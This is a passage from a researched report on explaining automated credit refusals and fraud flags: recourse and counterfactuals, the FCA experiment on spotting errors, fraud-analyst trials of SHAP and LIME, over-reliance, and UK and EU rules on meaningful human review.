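| German credit, boosted trees | 11.8 | 68.2 | 20.0 | 99.1 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6 | 72.4 | 12.0 | 46.8 |
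| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 11.5 | 76.0 | 12.5 | 43.3 |

The last column overstates how often SHAP was at fault. In the first row, 59.0% of refused applicants could not have qualified by changing any one factor, so their notices had no responsive factor to list. Another 18.3% could have qualified by changing one factor, but their notices listed none of the factors that would have worked. They make up about 45% of the applicants who could have qualified this way, which is still a high failure rate. LIME did worse on the same model, with no responsive factor in 92.7% of its notices.

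Leaving out factors that nobody can change helped only a little, reducing SHAP's figure in the first row from 77.3% to 70.3%. The results come from simplified data, and the researchers ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone, so real applicants would have fewer options.

Naming a responsive factor may not be enough either, because the model may respond to it in unexpected ways. In a version of the Give Me Some Credit data with exact amounts, one person was using 99% of her available credit. The boosted-tree model would have approved her at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could have qualified by a change in income alone only if he or she earned at least 581 less. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME notices listed even one factor that could lead to approval on its own, would keep doing so beyond some threshold, and had to change in the direction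 most people would expect. A lender can avoid such reversals by training its model so that an improvement in a factor, such as a higher income, never lowers the score.

Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could withhold explanations from people with no recourse and alert developers or regulators instead. A US lender cannot withhold the principal reasons for a refusal, because Regulation B entitles every refused applicant to them. The lender could use responsiveness scores to identify which reasons need a warning, but not to replace those reasons.

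### Applicants with no route to approval

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, test whether a person has recourse by listing the records she could reach through feasible changes and running the model on each. If the model approves any of them, she has recourse. If it approves none, this proves she has no recourse only when the list is complete. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

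On the invented scorecard, simple arithmetic is enough to tell whether an applicant can reach 200 by improving utilisation and recent applications. These two factors are worth at most 125 points together, so anyone with fewer than 75 points for history and delinquencies cannot. A young borrower with 10 points for history and 60 for delinquencies would score only 195 even with full points for both.

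*Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for whole groups like this in models that add up weighted inputs. The method needs the model and a description of possible applicants, but no customer data, so a lender or an outside auditor can run it before any applicant is refused. Checking past applicants one by one can miss such a group if none of them belonged to it.

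Lenders can sometimes change a model that leaves applicants no way to qualify. In credit card data on 30,000 people, Ustun and colleagues traced this lack of recourse to a factor that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted. They note that a developer could use recent defaults instead, so that an old default would eventually stop counting. They also found that when they left people under 35 out of the training data, the median young adult had to move at least 66 percentiles on some factor to qualify, compared with 14 when the data included them.

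The age of an applicant's oldest account is an awkward case, because he cannot change it but it increases as he waits. If a young borrower's history will move into a higher band in March and earn him five more points, the lender could tell him so. He could then wait until March instead of looking for something else to fix.

### Whether people follow the advice

Barocas and colleagues called in 2019 for research on what people do when they receive these explanations. Studies that follow refused applicants until they reapply still seem to be scarce, and most of the evidence is about opinions. According to a summary in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people generally find counterfactual explanations more actionable than lists of important factors, but suggestions that don't fit their needs may be worse than such a list. People are also more willing to accept an automated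 decision when the recommendation seems reasonable, which could benefit a lender even if the recommendation never helped anyone get a loan.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) revisits an experiment in which participants in Japan imagined that a lender had refused them and rated five possible changes. It replaces the participants with AI models and uses 200 plans for 39 rejected applicants from the German credit data. For GPT-5 mini, smaller changes went with greater willingness to make them (correlation 0.50). Stated willingness in an imagined case, especially from a simulated person, is weak evidence that someone will spend seven months paying down a credit card.

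The closest evidence from real borrowers is a field experiment by Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, reported in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* The experiment included more than 400,000 people repaying student loans, and the researchers told some borrowers they could see their FICO score, a widely used US credit score. Those borrowers made fewer late payments, and their scores rose. Information about credit can therefore change behaviour, but these borrowers received a score rather than a plan, and the results do not show whether anyone later got a loan they had previously been refused.

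A lender could fill this gap by explaining, in a random half of its refusal letters, what the applicant could change to be approved. It would need to record repayment as well as later approvals. If advised applicants reached the score needed for approval but defaulted more often than others with the same score, they would have learned to raise their scores without becoming safer borrowers.

### The case for notices that promise nothing

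Some would say that this asks too much of a refusal notice, whose purpose is to inform people and expose discrimination. As Barocas and colleagues explain the reasoning, a person deserves to know what counted against her whether or not she can change it. On this view, a factor she cannot change, such as the school default rate in the Earnest case, may be the one she most needs to see.

Advice about the easiest change could hide such a factor. Suppose a lender deducts 60 points from applicants who live in a certain district, and one of them could make up the difference by repaying $3,000 of card debt. A counterfactual explanation would mention only the debt, so she would conclude that the refusal was within her control. Wachter and colleagues themselves caution that an explanation that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

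The history of US law partly supports this view. ECOA is an anti-discrimination statute, and Regulation B does not require lenders to tell applicants how to qualify. But Barocas and colleagues quote legislative history that also describes an educational purpose, which is for applicants to learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". One of its examples is having lived in the area for only a short time, which an applicant can understand but can fix only by waiting.

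These arguments are good reasons not to replace the principal reasons with the easiest changes. They are not reasons to leave an applicant thinking that the first factor on her list is an instruction. The invented lender could keep its list and add:

> These factors lowered your score the most. If your card utilisation had been under 30% and you had made no more than one application to other lenders in the past 12 months, you would have scored 202, and we would have approved your loan. Improving only one of these would not have been enough. We may change our requirements before you apply again.

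## Reasons that reveal a mistake

A lender that tells an applicant how to qualify next time is assuming that it was right to refuse her. If it was wrong, she should not have to repay $3,000 and wait seven months to qualify. She needs a reason that lets her see the mistake and prove it.

### Wrong data and flawed logic

A data error is a false or outdated fact about the applicant. Suppose the invented applicant owes only $1,300 on her cards because she repaid $3,200, but the card issuer failed to report the repayment, and two of the three applications in her bureau file belong to someone with the same name. Her true utilisation is 26%, which earns 60 points instead of 20, and her single application earns 47 points instead of 30. Her correct score is 202, so the lender should have approved the loan. If she noticed and corrected only the wrong balance, her score would be 185 and the lender would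 still refuse her.

A logic error is a fault in how the lender uses correct facts. Suppose another applicant asks three lenders about the same car loan in one week, and the scorecard counts these as requests for three loans. His bureau file is accurate, so disputing it would not help, and he has to persuade the lender that its scorecard is wrong.

A card statement can settle a dispute about a balance, but errors in a lender's logic are harder to prove because lenders refuse people based on risk, and some of those people would have repaid. If 30 of every 100 refused applicants would have defaulted, the lender may have judged the risk of all 100 correctly, even though the other 70 would have repaid.

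### The FCA's experiment

In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the FCA, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people notice both kinds of error. They recruited 8,860 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 2,215.

Each participant imagined being five different credit card applicants. For each one, participants saw a profile, which they had to treat as true, and a message from the lender with its decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say that they did not know. The groups saw different explanations:

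| Explanation | Data shown | Importance and effect of each factor | Source of data and average of past applicants | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data list | All six available items | No | Yes | No |
| Factor list | Only items the algorithm used | Yes | No | No |
| Combined notice | Only items the algorithm used | Yes | Yes | No |
| Combined notice with rule | Only items the algorithm used | Yes | Yes | Yes |

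The algorithm was a simple decision tree that predicted missed payments. It correctly accepted one applicant, correctly refused another, and wrongly refused three:

- **Wrong data:** the algorithm used a record of one debt collection account, but the applicant's profile showed none.
- **Overreliance on one factor:** the algorithm refused someone because of one debt collection account, despite an income of £180,000 and a card utilisation of 11%.
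- **Missing factor:** the algorithm refused someone with a late payment and high utilisation without considering an income of £280,000.

The main outcome was the share of the five decisions that a participant judged correctly. The table gives the results for the data list and, for the other explanations, the percentage-point difference from the data list. These figures come from the unadjusted regressions in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025). The FCA did not publish confidence intervals, so the approximate 95% intervals in brackets are derived from its figures.

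| Outcome | Data list | Factor list | Combined notice | Combined notice with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions judged correctly | 82.1% | −2.3 (−3.4 to −1.2) | −3.3 (−4.4 to −2.2) | −7.4 (−8.5 to −6.3) |
| Challenged wrong data | 92.5% | +2.9 (1.5 to 4.3) | +2.8 (1.4 to 4.2) | +0.5 (−1.0 to 2.0) |
| Challenged overreliance | 76.8% | −5.3 (−7.9 to −2.7) | −5.9 (−8.5 to −3.3) | −17.9 (−20.6 to −15.2) |
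| Challenged missing factor | 51.3% | −11.3 (−14.2 to −8.4) | −14.6 (−17.5 to −11.7) | −19.8 (−22.6 to −17.0) |
| Felt they had enough information | 62.4% | +11.7 (9.0 to 14.4) | +13.4 (10.7 to 16.1) | +16.1 (13.5 to 18.7) |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72.3% | +6.2 (3.7 to 8.7) | +4.7 (2.1 to 7.3) | +4.2 (1.6 to 6.8) |

Adjusting for age and sex changed these estimates by less than one point. More than 90% of participants in every group judged the two correct decisions correctly, and the groups did not differ significantly.

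The factor list made people slightly more likely to challenge wrong data and clearly less likely to challenge flawed logic. The gain on wrong data was smaller than the five points the FCA had set as a meaningful difference when planning the experiment, and the losses on flawed logic were larger. The better explanation for a lender would depend on its mix of data and logic errors. If its logic errors were split evenly between the two kinds in the experiment, the factor list would produce more challenges to wrong refusals only when data errors caused more than about 74% of those refusals.

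The factor list looks better if we count only participants who challenged the decision and also identified what was wrong. Those who challenged chose a reason from a menu. In the wrong-data case, 69% of challengers with the data list correctly chose the option about data entry errors, compared with 80% with the factor list. Of all participants with the data list, about 64% both challenged the decision and gave the right reason, compared with 76% of those with the factor list. For the missing factor, the figures were 31% with the data list and 16% with the factor list. Few people identified overreliance under any explanation, mostly because they chose the similar option that the algorithm had ignored something important. On this stricter measure, the factor list would be better once data errors made up about 46% of the lender's mistakes.

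The stricter measure is closer to a real dispute. The lender in the experiment warned that it would reconsider only if the applicant gave "a valid, appropriate reason".

### Why the data list had opposite effects

In the wrong-data case, the factor list had only one row, the debt collection account, while the data list had six. Participants who saw the factor list therefore had only one figure to compare with the profile. Belton and colleagues suggest that the error was easier to spot because the list contained less other information. If so, a factor list would lose this advantage when an algorithm used many factors.

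The data list may have helped people spot flawed logic because it showed the applicant's £180,000 income beside an average of £43,166, which would make many readers wonder why the lender had refused. The factor list showed only the debt collection account, marked "most important". Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw how the algorithm worked checked whether it had followed its own logic rather than whether that logic was sound. According to the summary on the FCA's *Credit where credit is due* page, the researchers had not anticipated this pattern, and the experiment did not test either suggestion.

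The decision rule provides the best evidence for the second one, because the two combined notices differed only in whether they included it. Adding the rule reduced challenges to overreliance by 11.9 points (9.1 to 14.7) and challenges to the missing factor by 5.3 points (2.5 to 8.1). In the overreliance case, fewer people objected even though the rule fully disclosed the fault, which was that the algorithm rejects anyone with a debt collection account.

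The comparison between the data list and the factor list is less clear, because the factor list both described the algorithm's logic and left out the data the algorithm had not used. No group saw all six items with the important ones marked, so leaving out income may have done more harm than describing the logic. A lender could test this by adding a sentence such as "We did not consider your income" to its factor list.

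The data list might also have made people more suspicious in general. The group that saw it accepted the correct refusal about as often as the other groups, which counts against this. But the refused applicant had four debt collection accounts and was using 96% of their credit limit, so hardly anyone would have objected. A borderline refusal would have been a better test.

The results on flawed logic also depend on the researchers' own predictions of missed payments, which they used to judge which refusals were wrong. A participant could reasonably think that someone who earns £280,000, has paid late and has repaid only 2% of their credit is a poor risk. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that a model explanation and human intuition together can show at most that the model makes errors somewhere among similar cases. Most models do, so this is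 weak evidence that a particular decision was wrong, and it is no evidence if the intuition is mistaken. Participants could verify the error only in the wrong-data case.

### Ratings, understanding and judgement

Participants who saw the decision rule were the most likely to feel they had enough information, but they were the worst at judging the decisions. They were also more confident about disagreeing with a decision they thought was wrong, but that doesn't help people who haven't noticed the mistake. Helpfulness ratings were between 92% and 95% in all four groups. A lender that chose its letters by customer satisfaction could therefore pick the one that leaves customers least able to spot mistakes.

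The explanations also had mixed effects on understanding. The three that showed importance raised the share of participants who could identify the most influential factor by 16 to 19 percentage points. But adding the rule to the combined notice lowered the share who understood that the algorithm only flagged applications for staff to review, from 45% to 34%. The rule ended with "then Reject the application", which may have led participants to think the algorithm decided alone.

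By contrast, Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, found hints that the explanations people find hardest to understand help them most in catching an AI's mistakes. In their study, 288 online participants acted as lenders and decided on eight loan requests each, with different kinds of AI help or none. Participants rated counterfactual explanations as harder to understand than lists of factors. Those who saw counterfactuals may have decided more accurately than those without AI help, but the difference missed the study's significance threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.015). An exploratory analysis suggests that the gain came mainly when the AI was wrong, though a larger study would need to confirm this.

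Other studies of credit explanations have measured only opinions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) included a credit-risk scenario. Explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and their trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The ratings do not show whether people understood more or whether the extra trust was justified.

*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) asked people which of two pieces of feedback from a bank was more useful. In one example, the shorter version tells a rejected applicant that the bank would still have refused a much smaller loan, and the longer version adds that this is because she is 57. The added reason could give her grounds to complain of age discrimination, but asking which version is more useful cannot show whether anyone would notice those grounds.

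People can also understand everything an explanation shows and still misinterpret it. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (*Explanation Navigator*, 2026) interviewed nine people about a refused credit limit increase. Four assumed that if a factor had lowered the score, the size and sign of its contribution showed how changing the factor would affect the score. A chart of SHAP values does not show this. Presenting several kinds of explanation side by side did not reliably correct such mistakes, because people tended to keep their first interpretation and look for support for it.

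The same researchers then tested 316 people online. One group saw only SHAP charts and answered ten questions about two applicants. The charts contained the answers to four questions, and the right response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation". The group got 67.6% of the answerable questions right but only 49.3% overall, which implies about 37% on the unanswerable ones. Another group first practised with a chatbot that pointed out what a chart could not show and then offered a more suitable explanation. This group got 76.0% right overall, without access to the chatbot during the test. They also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell". But they had to ask the chatbot at least ten questions while practising, which is more than many refused applicants would do.

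### From a spotted error to a new decision

The FCA's participants finished their task when they clicked "I challenge the decision", but a real applicant would still have to prove her case. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) separates the question "Why this decision?" from "Was it correct?" and argues that an applicant can understand a refusal without having the evidence to challenge it.

An applicant can often get evidence of a data error herself. The applicant in the invented example could order her bureau file, compare it with her card statement and dispute the balance and the two applications that are not hers. The bureau would ask the firms that reported these items to check them. If they agreed with her, the bureau would correct the file, but the refusal would stand because the lender had scored the old file. She would have to ask the lender to reconsider. If she gave up and applied elsewhere,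 the lender's scorecard would count one more application against her.

If the error is in the lender's logic, the lender holds most of the evidence. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that a counterfactual gives an applicant grounds for a challenge if it changes only a factor that the lender should not have used, and the decision changes too. The smallest change that would get her approved may involve different factors, so one counterfactual may not both support a challenge and show her how to get approved. The number of counterfactuals also grows exponentially with the number of suspect factors. Five factors can change in 31 combinations, too many to list in a letter. The lender could instead run these tests when an applicant disputes its logic, which would make her legal right to contest the decision more useful.

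Applicants can drop out at every step of getting an error corrected. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people because of data errors. If 20% check their files, 64% of those recognise the error, half of these dispute it, and 80% of the disputes succeed, then 51 people get their loans. Raising recognition to 76%, roughly the difference between the FCA's two lists, would raise the number to 61. Doubling the number who check their files would raise it to 102. In this example, a free copy of the bureau data with every refusal might achieve more than a better explanation.

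The example also shows why the share of disputes that succeed can mislead. The lender could truthfully report that 80% of disputes changed the outcome, although 949 of the 1,000 wrong refusals still stood. A low rate could mean either that the lender makes few mistakes or that it rejects valid complaints.

### A trial with real applicants

The FCA's participants earned money for correct answers, so they had some reason to pay attention. But they could not lose a loan, and challenging a decision took no time or effort. They knew the algorithm could make errors, and three of the five decisions they saw were wrong. They also had the true profile in front of them, whereas a real applicant may not remember her card balance on the day the bureau recorded it. Still, an applicant who has never had a debt collection account would probably spot a false one immediately.

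Every FCA participant also saw some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the four explanations was better than none. The design in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) could help. Participants decide on a loan unaided, then decide again after seeing the AI's advice, and only some groups also see an explanation.

A lender could find out what helps real applicants by randomly varying its refusal letters. It would need to audit refusals whether or not the applicant complained, because otherwise it would miss the mistakes that nobody noticed. For each wrong refusal, it should record whether the applicant checked her data, disputed the decision and identified the right fault, and then whether she got a correction, a new decision and the loan. It should also count disputes over correct refusals, because a letter could expose more mistakes just by making everyone complain.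 Ratings of the letters would be useful only alongside these results.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 2% of refusals result from data errors, and a new letter raises the share of those applicants who dispute the decision from 10% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the 5% significance level, the lender would need about 680 wrong refusals in each group, which means about 34,000 refusals in each. Auditing that many files would be expensive. A lender that already varied its letters at random could learn more cheaply when it discovered a faulty data feed, because it would know whom it had wrongly refused and could check which letters had led those people to complain before it found the fault.

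## Reasons a human reviewer can use

An applicant who spots a mistake in the lender's refusal still needs someone there to reverse it. In fraud detection, an employee may judge the case before the customer hears anything. An explanation helps these reviewers if it lets them tell the model's mistakes from its correct outputs more accurately, or just as accurately in less time. Two experiments with professional fraud analysts found little sign that common explanations do either.

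### What a reviewer sees and decides

Both experiments used payments to the same online retailer. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how the retailer's software and staff divide the work. A model gives each payment a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The software approves payments that score under 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the payments in between, plus some flagged by the retailer's own rules. For each payment, an analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, details of the buyer's device and location, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the payment, reject it or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer.

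An underwriter reviews loan applications using the application form, the bureau file and the score, and can ask for documents such as payslips.

Accuracy, the share of cases a reviewer judges correctly, and time per case are the obvious measures of this work. But they don't show whether the reviewer improves on the model. For that, a firm needs two override rates. The correct override rate is the share of the model's wrong outputs that the reviewer reverses, and the mistaken override rate is the share of its right outputs that she reverses. In a queue of flagged payments, they are:

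correct override rate = honest payments released / all honest payments in the queue

mistaken override rate = fraudulent payments released / all fraudulent payments in the queue

If a reviewer released payments at random, the two rates would be about equal. The more the first rate exceeds the second, the better she separates honest payments from fraud. Lenders find these rates harder to measure because when an underwriter confirms a refusal, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

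### The first experiment

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three professional analysts to judge 1,300 past payments from the retailer's review queue. The researchers, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, knew which payments were fraudulent and chose a sample in which half were. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data and the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six inputs that had contributed most to the score, with red for those that raised it and green for those that lowered it. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which explains models built from decision trees.

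| Information shown | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Honest payments rejected | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

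The score made the analysts faster but cut their accuracy to about that of a coin toss. Explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy. Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant, but Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant.

The analysts liked LIME's explanations least, possibly because the explanations varied so little. One input appeared in 89.7% of them, while TreeInterpreter's most common input appeared in 45.3% of its explanations.

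### The second experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Feedzai, repeated the experiment in a setting closer to the analysts' job. They gave the same three analysts 500 previously unseen payments in each condition. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the real queue, and the analysts could now escalate a case. The researchers also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing inputs chosen at random and the other listing irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an internet address.

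They also changed the main measure from accuracy to "percent dollar regret" (PDR), the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

PDR = total cost of wrong decisions / total value of honest payments

An honest payment of $100 counts as $400, because the researchers estimated the customer's future purchases at another $300. Rejecting it costs $80, based on a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing the $300 in future purchases. Approving a fraudulent payment of $100 costs $300. An escalated case counts as correct but adds ten minutes to the decision time.

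| Information shown | PDR | Seconds per payment | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Honest payments rejected | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
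| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

The researchers wanted a measure besides accuracy because an analyst can score well on it without catching any fraud. An analyst who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than in any of these conditions.

This time the score helped, saving the analysts about 28 seconds per payment, of which about 22 came from fewer escalations. It also raised their accuracy, but PDR hardly changed because they rejected fewer honest payments without catching more fraud.

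None of the real explanations significantly improved PDR or accuracy, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Even so, the analysts said they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with the real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone. They rated the fake explanations much lower than the real ones, but their overall results were similar with both. This suggests that they got little from the content of the real explanations.

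### Why the second result was less favourable

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to the more realistic design. Analysts used to a queue with 15% fraud may approve most of what they see, which produces many errors in a sample that is half fraud.

But the mix of payments and the new measure do not fully explain the difference. Explanations would still appear to help if the error rates from the first experiment applied to a queue with 15% fraud. Accuracy would rise from about 72% with the score alone to between 78% and 80% with explanations, and PDR would fall from about 14% to about 12% if all payments were the same size.

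The analysts' performance with the score alone changed more. They caught 25.0% of the fraud and rejected 19.6% of the honest payments in the first experiment, but caught 49.3% and rejected 12.0% in the second, so there was much less lost performance for explanations to restore. The score-only result in the first experiment came from just 200 payments, so the poor performance could be partly chance, or the unfamiliar mix may have made the analysts worse.

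The second experiment is the better guide to this queue, but it does not prove that explanations have no effect. The analysts caught 38% to 41% of the fraud with real explanations and 49% with the score alone. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent payments, so the difference could be chance or real harm. Both experiments also added information in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. The analysts received no feedback on their mistakes, though such feedback helps them learn in their normal work.

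In interviews, the analysts said it would help them more to have reasons they could easily verify against other data, a record of how accurate such explanations had been on earlier payments, and the important information on one screen. One analyst said he or she stopped using the explanations if they did not make sense, and worked faster. Similar experiments with underwriters seem scarce.

### Accepting a wrong output

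Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. An explanation can encourage this by making a wrong output look well founded. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the evidence as conflicting, since explanations have helped people use AI more efficiently in some studies and increased over-reliance in others.

Explanations written by a language model helped people judge an AI's answers in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and recovered from 27.5% of its mistakes. With a language model's explanation, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Explanations by human experts also raised both figures, but by less.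 The language model's explanations reduced over-reliance, although participants still failed to recover from more than half of the mistakes.

This result may not carry over to fraud. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument given for an answer, but a payment record might show that the delivery address is new without showing whether the customer has moved.

Reviewers may also find explanations least helpful when they most need them. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 208 online workers checked factual claims with help from a language model. The workers found its explanations especially helpful when its advice was correct or highly confident. The fraud analysts in the experiments above, however, review the payments the model is least sure about.

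Some designs may reduce over-reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites evidence that explaining the AI's uncertainty can help by drawing attention to inconsistencies in its output. It also mentions designs that get people to evaluate the AI's input before they make a final decision. Another option is to show similar past cases. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* describes earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who tested two kinds of explanation on people without expertise. Showing examples improved overall performance, while highlighting the important inputs did not. The finding fits what the fraud analysts asked for, but it needs testing on professionals. A note that combined these ideas might read:

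> This payment scored 580 out of 1,000, mainly because the customer has not used this delivery address before. The model has no data on whether the customer has moved, so the reviewer can check the account for a recent change of address. One of the two most similar past payments was fraudulent.

The analyst learns from this note where the model might be wrong and how to check. If she had only a list of six coloured inputs, she would have to work that out herself.

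### When a review counts as human involvement

Data protection law gives firms a reason to show that their reviewers do more than confirm outputs. The GDPR's limits apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, though under the SCHUFA ruling a score can itself count as such a decision. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) cites European guidelines that a firm cannot avoid these limits "by fabricating human involvement".

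The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), set out conditions for meaningful involvement in draft guidance in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- have the authority and discretion to change it;
- have suitable training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
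- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects reviewers to meet these conditions for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because some decisions would take effect without review. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (August 2026) reports that the ICO planned to finalise the guidance before issuing a statutory code, which it did not expect to take effect until 2027.

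In its 2025 consultation draft, the Dutch data protection authority warns that a review may not be meaningful if the reviewer cannot consider facts that the algorithm did not use. For example, an algorithm may treat a very large amount as a sign of fraud when the customer has only misplaced a comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the customer's address is protected. The reviewer may need to contact the customer to find out. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the final guidance, published in July 2025, kept the requirement to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

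A reviewer can also have formal authority but little freedom to use it. In one of the Dutch draft's examples, an intermediary that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. A bank could have the same effect by setting a target for cases per hour. The ICO's conditions set no minimum time per case, and the time needed varies, since a reviewer may recognise a misplaced comma within a minute but needs longer to phone a cardholder.

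The review must also come before the decision takes effect. A bank that freezes an account automatically and reviews it the next day has already made a decision without a human, and the ICO cites such a freeze as an example of a decision that can be significant. The Dutch authority applied similar reasoning when it fined the ride-hailing company Uber almost €825 million in 2026. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, CNIL, the Dutch authority found that Uber had made automated decisions by suspending drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings without any human involvement. Uber responded that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that a human reviewed such cases before any permanent deactivation, Euronext reported. The Dutch authority's decision is open to appeal, according to National Law Review's *Automated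 Decision-Making*.

How often a reviewer agrees with the system can show whether the conditions hold in practice. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises ICO advice that firms flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show they have genuinely assessed its outputs. These reviewers' decisions may count as solely automated. Frequent agreement alone proves little if the model is nearly always right, but in a fraud queue where most flags are wrong, it is a clear warning that the reviewer is not assessing them.

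### One queue, several reviewers

The bank in the earlier example flagged 800 fraudulent payments and 4,995 honest ones. Suppose every payment is for $100 and mistakes cost the bank what they cost the retailer in the second experiment. The table compares a reviewer who confirms every flag with one who has a hypothetical explanation, good enough that they release 80% of the honest payments and only 5% of the fraudulent ones. The third row uses the error rates of the real analysts who had only the score.

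| Reviewer | Honest payments released | Fraudulent payments released | Accuracy | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms every flag | 0 | 0 | 13.8% | $399,600 |
| Has an explanation that separates the two | 3,996 | 40 | 82.1% | $91,920 |
| Performs like the analysts with the score alone | 4,396 | 406 | 82.7% | $169,720 |
| Releases everything | 4,995 | 800 | 86.2% | $240,000 |

The first reviewer blocks all the fraud but adds nothing to the model's decisions. On these assumptions, the bank would lose less by releasing every flagged payment. The second and third reviewers are almost equally accurate, but the third lets through ten times as much fraud. The second reviewer overrides the model on 80% of the legitimate payments it flags and 5% of the fraudulent ones. For the third reviewer, those rates are 88% and 51%.

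To help the second reviewer, a reason must be more common among flagged payments that are fraudulent than among those that are honest. Suppose "unusually large amount" appears on 90% of both groups. Of the payments with that reason, 13.8% are fraudulent, the same as in the whole queue, so the reason doesn't help the reviewer identify fraud. Suppose "new delivery address" appears on 60% of the fraudulent payments and 20% of the honest ones. That is 480 fraudulent payments and 999 honest ones, so 32.5% of the payments with that reason are fraudulent.

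A reason based on the customer's address may add little if the reviewer already has the score, because the score will already reflect the address. The reviewer learns more if she checks the account and finds a fact the model lacked, such as a recently reported move.

The checking takes time. At the average speeds in the second experiment, the queue would take about 83 hours with the score alone and 108 with SHAP explanations. The extra 25 or so hours would be well worthwhile if they led the third reviewer to work like the second, but in the experiment they produced no measurable improvement.

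The bank cannot tell these reviewers apart by counting overrides. The second reviewer releases about 70% of the queue. Someone who released 70% at random would have the same overall rate but let through about 560 frauds instead of 40. To calculate the two override rates separately, the bank has to know which payments were honest. Cardholders will usually report fraud that a reviewer released, but a customer whose honest payment was rejected may just use another card. The bank could contact a sample of those customers, or mix past payments with known outcomes into the queue. If it showed explanations for a random half of these test payments, it could also find out whether the explanations help its own staff.

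## Fraud decisions, where the reason may have to be withheld

A bank that blocks an honest payment can often fix the mistake by contacting the customer, but first it has to decide how much to explain. The person asking why the payment was blocked may be the thief, and a detailed answer could show them how to get the next one through. The bank also has only moments to decide whether to stop a payment, whereas a lender that refuses a loan has time to write a letter and rarely suspects the applicant of a crime.

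The US duty to list principal reasons does little to help these customers. Regulation B generally does not count a refusal to authorise a card payment in a shop as an adverse action, and an ordinary bank account is not credit.

A bank may withhold its reason for a fraud decision because the law forbids it from revealing that it has reported a customer to the authorities, because an explanation would expose how it detects fraud, or because it fears a lawsuit over what it says. A customer who hears only "for security reasons" cannot tell which of these applies.

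### The American rule on suspicious activity reports

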